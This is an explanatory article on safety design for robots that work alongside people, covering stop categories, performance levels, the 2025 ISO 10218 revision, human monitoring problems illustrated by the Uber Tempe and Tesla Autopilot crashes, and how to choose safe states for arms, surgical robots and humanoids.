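# Control handover, fault recovery and safe states in robots that work with people

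## What a collaborative robotic system is, and the terms for its faults and stops

A collaborative robotic system consists of a robot, its controller, its safety equipment and the people who share its space or its task. Most factory arms work apart from people. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, describes fences, interlocked gates and presence sensors as the usual means of keeping workers away from an arm in automatic operation. A collaborative system removes that separation for at least part of the work. A person may load parts while the arm moves, steady a workpiece for it, or take over when it gets stuck.

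Before a collaborative robotic system runs, its designer has to decide who is in control at each moment, what state the robot goes to when something fails, and how people get it working again.

### The example cell

In an invented work cell, a robot arm on a bench picks metal brackets out of a bin and sets them in a tray. A worker on the far side of the tray takes each bracket, inspects it and clips on a rubber seal. The equipment is ordinary except for the learned controller, a neural network that is trained on recorded picks and turns camera images into motions. A separate, much simpler safety controller only checks limits and triggers stops. A light curtain, which is a row of infrared beams, runs between the worker and the tray, close enough to the tray that nobody can stand between them. A red emergency stop button is within the worker's reach.

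In the standards, a "robot application" includes the gripper, the brackets, the task program and the intended use. Once the application has been safeguarded to protect people, it is a "robot cell". As Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* points out, a cell does not need a fence. Light curtains, scanners or the arm's own safety functions can protect people instead.

A pick starts with a camera image. The learned controller computes a target for the gripper, the robot controller converts the target into joint angles, and the drives feed current to the motors. Sensors in the joints report position and speed to the safety controller, which compares them with fixed limits, such as a top speed for the tool. The safety controller allows the motion as long as the readings stay within those limits, even if the arm is reaching for the wrong bracket.

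The worker reaches for a bracket while the arm is still over the tray. The worker's hand blocks a beam of the light curtain, the curtain's output switches off, and the safety controller commands the drives to stop the arm. The stop signal does not pass through the learned controller, so a badly trained network cannot delay it.

DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from the German accident insurers to the general standard for safety-related machine controls, describes such a route as a chain from sensors through logic to the elements that control power. The chain carries out a safety function, here "stop the arm when something breaks the curtain". Under the standard itself (ISO, 2023), the chain can begin at the roller of a position switch and end at the main contacts of a contactor, the heavy relay that feeds the motors. A practical reason to keep the neural network out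 of the chain is that the standard's section on safety software, as DGUV note, contains no specific requirements for software that uses artificial intelligence, so it would give a designer no criteria for judging the network.

Here, "handover" means the passing of control between person and machine, though roboticists often use the word for passing an object. For example, if a bracket jams and the worker picks up the teach pendant (the hand-held unit for programming and moving the arm) to back the gripper off, control passes from the robot to the worker. The rule for keeping handovers orderly is "single point of control", which a draft of the robotics vocabulary ISO 8373 defines as the ability to operate a robot so that only one source can start its motion and no other source can override that one (ISO, 2025). Universal Robots plans to apply the rule by giving whoever holds the pendant full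 authority (*Safety FAQ*). Outside software needs explicit permission to command the arm, and the person holding the pendant can always take control back.

### Faults, failures and the safe state

Engineers use "fault" and "failure" loosely in conversation, but the difference matters once a system has backups. ISO (2015), in the previous edition of ISO 13849-1, defined a failure as the event in which an item loses its ability to perform a required function, and a fault as the state of being unable to perform it. A somewhat wider usage suits robots with learned controllers. In this usage, a fault is a defect or abnormal condition in a part of the system, which may or may not lead to a failure, and a failure is the loss of a function the system was meant to perform.

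Suppose two contactors in series can each cut power to the arm's motors. If the contacts of one weld together, the system has a fault, but it can still cut the power by opening the other. If the second also welds before anyone replaces the first, the system can no longer cut the power. ISO calls this kind of failure dangerous because it can leave the safety chain unable to act. A light curtain whose electronics fail and stop the arm unnecessarily has also failed, but this only interrupts production.

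The wider meaning of "fault" is useful for the learned controller because the network may mistake a grey glove for a bracket while every component works as built. Replacing parts would not correct that error. ISO's 2015 definition of failure does not apply to items made only of software. The closest term in the standard is "systematic failure", a failure that follows deterministically from some cause and that only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documentation can remove.

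A safe state is a condition in which the remaining risk is acceptable and which the system can hold until someone deals with the fault. The arm is in a safe state when it is at rest with its brakes on and its gripper still closed around its bracket. Cutting the power achieves most of this. A humanoid falls over when it loses power, so robots like it need another way to reach a safe state.

### Stops and stop categories

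A safeguard triggers a protective stop automatically to protect people, as the light curtain does when the worker's hand comes through. In the draft vocabulary, ISO adds that this stop keeps the program logic, so the arm can resume where it left off. A person triggers an emergency stop by pressing a device, and this stop supplements the other safeguards. In a manual for one of its arms, ABB describes the emergency stop as a state that overrides all other robot controls and lasts until someone resets it by hand. Microsoft's in-house *Robot Safety Basics* requires every robot cell to have both a protective stop and an independent emergency stop.

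The stop category specifies how the arm comes to rest, which neither name does. The electrical standard IEC 60204-1 defines each category by what happens to the power. The right-hand column below is based on how Universal Robots sets up its own arms.

| Stop category | Power | On the example arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut at once | The safety controller detects a fault in its own circuits. Every joint brakes as hard as it can, and the arm may leave its path. |
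| 1 | Cut after a controlled stop | The worker presses the red button. The arm slows down along its path, then loses power. |
| 2 | Kept on after a controlled stop | A hand breaks the light curtain. The arm halts and its motors hold it in place. |

Other makers pair stop types and stop categories differently. ABB's *Safety manual for robot* gives a choice of category 0 or 1 for both protective and emergency stops, so a light curtain wired to one of those inputs would cut the arm's power each time a hand came through. Specifying only "a protective stop" therefore doesn't determine whether the arm stays on its path or whether its motors stay powered.

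A Category 0 stop depends on almost nothing except the brakes, so it suits a fault in the safety circuits. Universal Robots' *Glossary* calls it an uncontrolled stop because the arm may swing off its path. A Category 2 stop lets work resume sooner and, as OSHA notes, reduces wear on the contactors. However, it leaves a powered arm next to a person's hand, so the safety controller has to monitor the standstill and force a harder stop if the arm moves.

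### Performance levels

A performance level grades how reliably a safety function works, from a (lowest) to e (highest), by its rate of dangerous failure per hour. Level d, the common grade for stopping a robot, covers rates from 10⁻⁷ up to just under 10⁻⁶ in the bands that Certifico lists. The worse end of that band is about one dangerous failure per million hours. At that rate, a cell that runs 4,000 hours a year would go 250 years between failures on average, but a company with 1,000 such cells should expect about four a year. At the better end, the company should expect one every two and a half years. Each failure means that the arm would not have stopped if a hand had come through at that moment, not that someone was injured. The rate covers the whole chain of parts that performs the safety function, and is usually calculated by adding the parts' rates. With plausible, made-up figures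 of 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ for the light curtain, 1 × 10⁻⁷ for the safety controller and 2 × 10⁻⁷ for the power stage, the sum is 3.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is within the band for level d.

The grade depends not only on the arithmetic but also on the structure of the circuits, how many of their own faults they detect, and the quality of the design work. Universal Robots reaches level d with two independent channels that monitor each other, so that no single fault disables the function. In the standard, this structure is "Category 3", a term unrelated to stop categories.

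### Four ways of sharing space with an arm

ISO/TS 15066 (*Robots and robotic devices*), ISO's 2016 technical specification on collaborative robots, set out four ways for a person and a moving arm to share a space.

In a **monitored stop**, the arm halts when a person enters its workspace. It stays still, with its power on, until the person leaves. OSHA notes that designers never use this method alone but combine it with one of the other three. The system must keep detecting the person the whole time.

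In **hand guiding**, a person moves the robot's arm directly while holding down a control, and the arm stops when they let go. In OSHA's example, a worker steers a robot to a heavy box and then to a truck. The robot does all the lifting but moves only when the worker guides it.

**Speed and separation monitoring** uses sensors to track how close people are to the arm, which slows or stops before anyone can touch it. In the simplest version, the arm just stops when someone enters the monitored area and resumes after everyone has left.

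**Power and force limiting** allows the robot to touch a person, provided the contact is too weak to injure. The designer can achieve this with an arm too light and slow to do harm, or with force sensing that stops a stronger one. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* distinguishes transient contact, in which the arm pushes a body part that is free to move away, from quasi-static contact, in which it clamps the body part against something. The designer has to check both force and pressure. A broad padded surface usually reaches the force limit first, while a sharp edge usually reaches the pressure limit first.

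The example cell combines the first and third methods in their simplest form, since the curtain stops the arm and the arm stays stopped and monitored until the hand withdraws. A busier cell might add the fourth method. OSHA reports that designers commonly let an arm run fast while nobody is near and, when someone approaches, slow it to a speed at which contact would be harmless. The rules for restarting are covered under recovery.

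### What the 2025 revision of ISO 10218 changed

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the arm as the manufacturer supplies it, and Part 2 covers what the integrator builds around it. ISO replaced the 2011 editions of both parts in February 2025 (ISO, 2025).

Much of the revision states explicitly what careful readers of the old text had to infer, most clearly for safety functions. Universal Robots counts 15 explicitly defined functions in the new Part 1, up from four, although its *Safer, Clearer, and More Explicit* puts the new number at more than twenty. The old edition required performance level d for almost all safety functions. IBF Solutions explains that the new Part 2 instead gives each function a default level, such as d for a protective stop and c for an emergency stop. A designer may depart from the default after a more thorough risk assessment.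 IBF Solutions describes the annex with these levels as informative, meaning advisory, but the standard's contents list marks it as normative, so an assessor should treat it as binding.

The new edition also incorporates most of ISO/TS 15066. Hand guiding, speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting each have their own clause in Part 2. The monitored stop, now called "monitored standstill", has moved to the safety functions, which fits its use as a component of the other methods.

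The third change is that ISO dropped the term "collaborative robot", on the ground that only an application can be developed, verified and validated as collaborative. In the bracket cell, an arm that limits its force correctly can still cut a hand if the bracket in its gripper has a raw edge. Swapping the brackets for foam blocks would change the risk without changing the arm. A designer therefore cannot rely on a certificate for the arm in place of an assessment of the cell.

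ISO (2025) does not cover places open to the public or hazards from a robot's mobility, so Part 2 would cover a factory humanoid's arms but not its walking. The EU listed both parts as harmonised standards on 7 September 2026, so manufacturers who follow them are presumed to conform with the legal requirements the standards cover. Universal Robots was still planning its own certification for January 2027, so for now an integrator may well be building a cell to the new edition around an arm certified to the old one.

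### The order of the designer's decisions

For the bracket cell, as for any collaborative system, the designer does best to start with the person's role, because it determines who will be within reach when something goes wrong and what that person can reasonably do about it. The choice of safe state depends on this. The designer then compares the time the arm needs to reach the safe state with the time a hand needs to reach the arm, which limits how long the system may take to detect a fault and respond. The machine will not be able to resolve some situations alone, so the designer also has to plan the handover of control to someone at the bench or far away. The next step is to set the recovery rules for clearing the stop and starting again. Testing comes last, and a bad result can require the designer to revise any of the earlier choices.

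## Deciding what the human is there to do

The worker's obvious job in the bracket cell is to inspect brackets and clip on seals. Somebody also has to free a stuck gripper, decide when the arm may start again and take responsibility for an injury. A designer can easily leave these duties to whoever is nearby without asking whether that person could perform them. There are at least five reasons for keeping a person in the system, and better AI would weaken some much more than others.

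### Why a person stays in the system

Designers don't foresee every situation. For example, if a supplier changes the coating on the brackets, the camera might pick up a reflection and the gripper might start closing on empty air. A worker can usually tell what has happened from general knowledge. Better AI weakens this reason for keeping a human there more than it weakens any other, because a more capable controller can handle more surprises, or at least recognise an unfamiliar scene and stop and wait. However, a cell can't be tested against situations nobody has imagined, so it is hard to show that the remaining surprises are few enough to leave to the machine.

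A person may also be needed for physical work, such as freeing a bracket wedged under the gripper or lifting the arm off a worker's wrist. Once the safety controller has cut the power, software can't move the arm. Better AI and hardware would reduce the need for a person, since a second robot could clear many jams. Rescuing a trapped worker is harder to automate, because a power failure that stopped the first robot may well have stopped the second. *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues, 2025) defines five levels of automation for nuclear plants, and even the highest leaves strategic decisions such as maintenance to people.

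The human's role in a restart is to give permission. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) gives authorising restarts after failures as an example of how people control a robot's role. The person who pressed the emergency stop knows why they pressed it, while the arm's sensors may not show that a colleague is still reaching behind the bin. Better sensing could supply much of this knowledge. The bracket cell already resumes by itself when a hand leaves the light curtain, because nobody can stand between the curtain and the tray. Restarting without a person after an emergency stop would require a change in the safety standards as well as better AI.

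Somebody also has to set the goals and limits, such as how fast the arm may move, which parts it may handle, and how much risk is acceptable for a given output. Choosing a speed limit means weighing the worker's safety against the company's output. An AI system may well predict the effects of that limit better than an engineer can, but someone still has to decide how much safety and output should each count.

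Unless the law changes, legal responsibility stays with people and companies because courts can punish them or order them to pay. The responsible person does not have to be on site, since a manufacturer can be liable for a design without having anyone in the factory. Of these duties, only the physical work and the checks before some restarts clearly need somebody at the cell.

### Bainbridge's argument

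Designers have often given the person on site one more duty, which is to watch the automation and take over if it fails. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why people tend to do this badly. The paper is about process plants and aircraft, but little in the argument depends on either:

1. A designer who considers the operator unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator keeps the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate.
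2. What remains is mostly monitoring the automation and taking over in abnormal conditions.
3. Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. A practised operator brings a process smoothly to a new setting. An operator who is out of practice overshoots, and then cannot tell whether the process is faulty or the correction was clumsy.
4. Taking over also requires knowledge of the process, which people build up by working with it, and a picture of its current state. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to form that picture.
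5. Monitoring provides little of this practice, and people are bad at it. Even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens.
6. Something is usually wrong when the operator has to take over, so the job then calls for more skill than normal operation does, from a person who has had less practice.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, in which people rarely need to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. Bainbridge also warned against trusting early results, because the first operators of an automated plant had often run it by hand, and their skill could hide a problem that would appear only with the next generation of operators.

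The remedies depend on how quickly a failure develops and what it costs to stop. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. If a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic whatever it costs. If no reliable response is possible and the consequences would be unacceptable, nobody should build the process. For slower failures, operators need regular practice, either on the real controls for a short time each shift or on a simulator.

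Stopping a bench-mounted arm causes little disruption, so nobody in the bracket cell needs to watch for dangerous motion. The skill workers there are most likely to lose is using the teach pendant. If the gripper jams twice a year, the worker will have half forgotten how to back it off, and will be trying to remember while a bracket is under strain. A few minutes' practice each month would remedy this.

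### Later evidence

Research since 1983 supports the claim that skills fade, but suggests that mental skills fade more than manual ones. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they used. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact, even if they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. This suggests that operators of the bracket cell should practise working out why the arm has stopped, as well as moving it.

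*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) reports similar evidence from doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths. In examinations without the AI, doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

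Mascherona and colleagues analysed the takeover itself by identifying how each control action could become unsafe. Their list includes a machine that requests help too late and a person who takes over without knowing the state of the process. They did this analysis on paper, but they also cite a 2010 incident at the Arkansas Nuclear One plant. Staff there did not properly complete the switch from automatic to manual control of the control rods, and reactor power rose rapidly within about 40 seconds.

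People can be a strength as well as a weak point. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that human factors specialists tend to treat variation in how people work as a liability, even though few of their usual remedies would work without it. In the bracket cell, a worker who tilts the bin because the last few brackets have slid into a corner departs from the procedure but keeps the cell running.

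### The case for removing the on-board fallback

If people cannot monitor a machine well, a designer can reasonably conclude that nobody should have to, and that the machine should be able to reach a safe state without human help. A bored monitor may be worse than none, because the designer relies on that person and leaves out an automatic safeguard that would have worked. As Bainbridge pointed out, a person also cannot check a computer's decisions in real time when the computer makes them faster and uses more information than the person can. Even an alert driver may need several seconds to take control, which is too long in many emergencies.

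In 2017, John Krafcik, then chief executive of the driverless-car company Waymo, told reporters that it had filmed test users napping and putting on makeup in cars travelling at speed, and had then dropped a feature that relied on drivers to take over. Waymo's taxis now carry passengers with nobody at the wheel.

The argument is hard to rebut for any machine that can stop safely by itself, but the system still depends on people after the driver is removed. Some of the work goes to remote staff, whom many vehicles may need at once, as happened during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025. Some goes to maintenance crews, who recover stranded machines and keep sensors clean. The rest goes to designers, who now decide in advance what a driver would have decided on the road. Bainbridge counted designers' errors among the major sources of operating problems, so giving designers these decisions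 carries a risk.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. Rafaela Vasquez sat at the wheel to monitor the road and take over in an emergency. The timings below come from the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

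| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches its classification between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object | Still looking down |
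| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and begins a one-second hold on braking, with no alert | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages, at 39 mph | Turns the steering wheel |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Two design choices explain most of the system's behaviour. Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. It also didn't account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

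Uber feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so the software waited a second while it checked the hazard or the driver took over. It would then brake hard only if this could prevent the collision altogether. By 1.2 seconds before impact, braking within Uber's limits could no longer prevent it. Braking at the permitted maximum of 7 m/s² from that moment would still have cut the impact speed to about 18 mph, if the brakes had reached full force at once. But Uber also limited the rate at which braking could build up to 5 m/s³, and under that limit the car would have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph. Uber later removed the one-second delay and raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³.

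Uber disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but it is strong evidence against relying on a human monitor, as Uber did after disabling a safeguard that worked without anyone's attention.

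Vasquez could have prevented the crash too. In a later test at the site, a police officer could see a similar figure from 637 feet, almost ten seconds away at the speed Vasquez's car was going. The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, but even half that distance would have left nearly five seconds. The NTSB found that Vasquez had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down, and that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Her lawyers said she was reading work messages on a company phone while the show played on another, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023).

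Bainbridge's argument would lead one to expect this inattention. Vasquez had completed the same loop 73 times with the system driving. Uber had originally put two people in each car but cut this to one in autumn 2017 so it could run more cars. Uber had cameras facing its drivers but seldom checked the footage. Even so, it caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez before the crash.

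The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its drivers as contributing factors. NTSB findings do not assign legal liability. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash.

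### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida jury divided the blame differently in 2025. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but leaves the driver responsible for watching the road. McGee pressed the accelerator, overriding Autopilot's 45 mph limit, and was travelling at 62 mph when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo.

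The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts both sides agreed on. The car detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the Chevrolet, but gave no warning and did not brake. According to the owner's manual, automatic steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla let drivers engage it on two-lane county roads like this one. In three months, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and resumed using Autopilot. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his use of the feature.

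Tesla blamed a distracted driver and said in a statement that the crash had "nothing to do with" Autopilot (Fortune, 2025). Parts of the record supported its defence. McGee accepted that it was his job to watch the road, and both sides agreed that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, although McGee had settled separately and was not a defendant. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) identifies two main criticisms of the design, that Tesla did not confine Autopilot to suitable roads and that it did not adequately check drivers' attention. The Express Tribune (2025) reported compensatory damages of $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla.

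The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla's appeal is pending, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) has asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict, arguing in part that it would require carmakers to adopt non-standard features. It also mattered that the victims were not driving. Marquette University Law School notes that in most states a driver who was 67% at fault would have recovered nothing from Tesla.

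The Arizona and Florida cases show that making a person responsible for monitoring may not protect the company that designed the job. This does not mean that the law has shifted responsibility from drivers to manufacturers, because the Arizona case was a criminal prosecution and the Florida case a civil claim. Both companies also had records of inattentive drivers but made too little use of those records. If the bracket cell's logs show workers clearing stops without looking at the arm, the employer should treat that as a fault in the cell's design, not just a disciplinary matter.

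### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, guard against trusting it too much, override its output, and stop it in a safe state. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks and autonomy, so Article 14 does not require a full-time monitor for every machine.

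In 2026 the EU changed when the AI Act's high-risk duties apply and how they apply to machinery. National Law Review reports that the amending Regulation 2026/1744 took effect on 27 July and moved the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For machinery, the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains that some of the AI Act's duties will no longer apply directly. Instead, the European Commission has to write the high-risk requirements, which include Article 14, into the EU's machinery regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* gives 2 August 2028 as the date by which these rules should apply. In *AI Omnibus deal*, the digital-rights group EDRi objects that companies can meanwhile deploy harmful systems without the full safeguards. The bracket cell would probably fall outside the high-risk rules in any case, because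 its neural network performs no safety function.

The machinery regulation, Regulation 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027. Its supervision rules cover autonomous mobile machinery, such as a driverless warehouse truck. A supervisor must be able to receive information from the machine remotely, but does not have to watch it continuously. The supervisor's remote commands may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. These rules do not apply to an arm bolted to a bench, but they could apply to a humanoid that walks between benches.

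The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes furthest in shifting responsibility from the person in the driver's seat to a company, which must answer for how an authorised self-driving vehicle drives. If someone on board must be able to take over, that person is the "user-in-charge" and is immune from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives itself. After a request to take over, the immunity ends when the time allowed for responding runs out. A licensed operator must oversee the vehicle on journeys with no user-in-charge. In 2025 the government said it aimed to put the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027.

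### Who does what in the bracket cell

The division of duties below gives the worker no task that consists only of monitoring. It draws on a point from Mavridou and colleagues, who treat checking the performance of both people and robots as a separate category of requirements. The legal entry describes a typical arrangement, and the details vary by country.

| Duty | Who performs it | What they need |
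|---|---|---|
| Stop the arm when a hand breaks the light curtain, and let it resume when the hand leaves | Safety controller | A circuit that works whether or not the worker is paying attention |
| Spot wrong or damaged brackets | Worker | Time to handle and inspect each one |
| Press the emergency stop | Worker or anyone nearby | A button within reach, in a design that is safe even if nobody presses it in time |
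| Free a jammed bracket | Worker | The pendant, sole control of the arm and regular practice |
| Free a trapped person | Trained colleague within earshot | A way to move the arm without power |
| Allow a restart after an emergency stop or fault | Worker for familiar causes, technician for others | A clear view of the cell and a display of what caused the stop |
| Set speed limits and permitted parts | Integrator and production engineer | A risk assessment, and settings that nobody can change from the bench |
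| Review records of stops and jams | Shift supervisor | Time to read them and authority to halt the cell |
| Answer for an injury | Manufacturer and integrator for the design, employer for its use and for training | A written division of duties, agreed before the cell runs |

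## Choosing the safe state

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI-controlled robots, points out that no single response to a failure is always safe. An immediate stop can do harm when a robot is balancing, carrying a load or touching a person. The designer therefore has to choose a safe state for each phase of the task.

### The procedure and its five questions

The designer first divides the task into phases and lists what could hurt someone in each, both while the machine moves and after it stops. A new phase begins wherever the hazards change. In the bracket cell, lifting a bracket out of the bin and setting it in the tray are separate phases because only the tray is within the worker's reach.

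The designer then proposes end conditions for each phase, such as "stopped with the brakes on" or "load lowered to the floor". Stopping a physical action halfway can create new risks, as Gill-Lakhowal (2026) warns in *Physical AI Safety*, so the end conditions have to cover a failure at any point in the phase. A factory may already have defined some of them. For instance, many control valves move to a set position when they lose power. Somebody still has to check that these arrangements cover everything the robot does.

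Each proposed end condition then has to pass five questions:

1. Safe for whom? A stop that protects the worker at the tray may drop a load on someone walking past. The answer has to include people who have nothing to do with the task.
2. For how long? The condition has to last until someone deals with the fault. That may take two minutes on a staffed line and a whole weekend in an empty warehouse.
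3. Does it last without power? The fault may itself be a power failure, so a condition that needs electricity also needs a backup supply.
4. Can it be reached from here? "Here" means the worst moment of the phase, with the fault already present. An arm with a dead shoulder motor cannot carry its load back to the rack.
5. Can people get out of it? The machine may stop with someone pinned against a table or shut behind a gate.

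An end condition that fails a question may still be worth keeping. The designer can add a battery or a release handle, or keep the condition as a fallback for when the machine cannot reach a better one. If no end condition passes, the task has to change so that nobody is near the machine during that phase.

### Five situations

Cutting the power is right for an arm that is already at rest with an empty gripper. Springs apply the brakes when the current stops, so the arm stays in place indefinitely and traps nobody. The designer mainly has to check for stored energy, since compressed air can close a gripper's fingers after the power is cut.

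Choosing a safe state is harder when the arm is holding a heavy load. Suppose it has lifted a 20 kg glass panel with suction cups when the power is cut. If the brakes take 0.1 seconds to grip and friction in the gears doesn't slow the fall, the panel drops about 5 cm (½ × 9.8 × 0.1²) before they stop it. Losing suction is a bigger problem. If the cups start with a holding force of 600 newtons, and leaks halve that force every minute once the pump stops, after about 95 seconds they can no longer hold the panel's weight of about 200 newtons, and it falls. The designer should therefore give the pump its own backup supply, and have the arm slow down under control and lower the panel onto a support before its motors lose power. If the fault prevents lowering, the arm should hold the panel where it is while people keep clear and bring a crane.

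When an arm is pressing a worker's hand against a table, cutting the power locks the brakes and keeps the hand clamped. The arm can stop this way at once and stay stopped without power, but it should instead back off and then hold still. ISO/TS 15066 models a hand as a spring with a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre and limits steady clamping force on it to 140 newtons, so a retreat of about 2 mm would free a hand clamped at the limit. The arm's joints also flex, so 1 or 2 cm is more sensible. Backing off requires power, working software and clear space to move into. A colleague needs a way to release the brakes by hand in case any of these is missing, and has to support the arm while doing so because it can sag onto the person underneath.

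In robot-assisted keyhole surgery, a surgeon at a console moves instruments that reach the patient's organs through small cuts. Cutting the power could leave an instrument rigid inside a breathing patient, and might also disable the motors that open its jaws. Opening the jaws is right when they are holding healthy tissue but dangerous when they are closing off a bleeding vessel. The robot cannot reliably detect which they are doing, so it should hold its position and grip and leave the next move to the surgeon. Holding still may be safe for only a few minutes, so the surgical team needs a tool that opens the jaws without power, a way to lift the instrument out, and the means to finish the operation by hand.

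A walking humanoid falls when it loses power. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, put the average humanoid at 163 cm and 66 kg, and warn that a collapsing robot could trap a child or an elderly person underneath. A 66 kg robot whose centre of mass drops 0.8 m releases about 520 joules, roughly as much as a 10 kg weight dropped from 5 m. The robot should finish its step, stand still, and then sit or kneel if it can.

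| Situation | Who is at risk | State to aim for | How long it lasts without power | Way out | Cut power at once? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm at rest, gripper empty | Anyone reaching into the cell | Brakes on, where it is | Indefinitely | Nobody is trapped | Yes |
| Arm holding a heavy load | Anyone under or beside the load | Load lowered onto a support, then brakes on | Indefinitely once lowered; until the grip fails if not | Keep clear and bring a crane | No |
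| Arm pressing on a person | The person | Backed off 1–2 cm, then brakes on | Indefinitely once clear | A colleague releases the brakes and supports the arm | No |
| Surgical instrument in a patient | The patient | Position and grip held until the surgeon decides | Minutes at most | Staff open the jaws with a tool and lift the instrument out | No |
| Walking humanoid | Anyone within falling distance | Step finished, standing, then seated | Standing: not at all. Seated: indefinitely, if the posture is stable | People move away | No |

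Only the arm at rest passes all five questions when its power is cut. "Power" also covers several circuits, and the panel example shows why a designer should specify the power to the motors, brakes and gripper separately.

### Why a humanoid's stop depends on software

A humanoid standing still is in an active safe state, which lasts only while its power and control software keep working. Its sensors measure its lean, its controller calculates how to correct it, and motors in its ankles, knees and hips make the correction. Without these corrections, a small lean roughly doubles every 0.2 seconds in a robot whose centre of mass is 0.9 m above the ground.

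China's new humanoid standards require a humanoid to update its measurements of its own joints and posture at least 200 times a second, according to *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), a Beijing Daily interview with one of the drafters. A robot that meets the standards therefore makes at least 120,000 updates while standing for ten minutes, whereas a bench-mounted arm with its brakes on needs none to hold its position.

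Engineers at Siemens call the resulting problem the "fail-passive gap". A fail-passive machine becomes harmless when it loses energy, and the main standards for safety controls and stop categories rely on this. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, located the gap by building as much of a normal safety chain as they could around a small humanoid, a Unitree G1, that moved cubes between two workstations. They used a light curtain, an emergency stop button and a safety controller, all of types that engineers can already certify. In a comparable Siemens design for ordinary machinery, the last link is a pair of contactors that cut the power. The rates of dangerous failure per hour add up as follows:

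| Part of the chain | Ordinary machine | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the need to stop | 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ | Similar parts, not yet calculated |
| Deciding to stop | 5.0 × 10⁻⁹ | Similar parts, not yet calculated |
| Carrying out the stop | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ (two contactors) | Unknown (wireless link, onboard computer and balancing software) |
| Total | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹, which meets level e | Unknown |

The G1's onboard computer is ordinary commercial hardware with no safety rating, and nobody has established how often its balancing software fails dangerously. Better sensors or a better safety controller would not provide that failure rate. The robot stayed upright in all 12 trials in which the researchers cut its communications, but 12 trials are too few to learn much about rare failures.

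The balancing software has to keep working after the robot stops, because a sensor that drops out, a motor that reaches its limit or a hard shove could topple a robot that has stopped safely. For an arm, a quicker stop usually ends the danger sooner, but Ding and colleagues point out that a humanoid that stops too abruptly may fall. They add that a humanoid caught with a foot in the air generally has to put it down before it can stand still. The designer has to ask whether the robot can reach a stable stance from the worst point of its stride.

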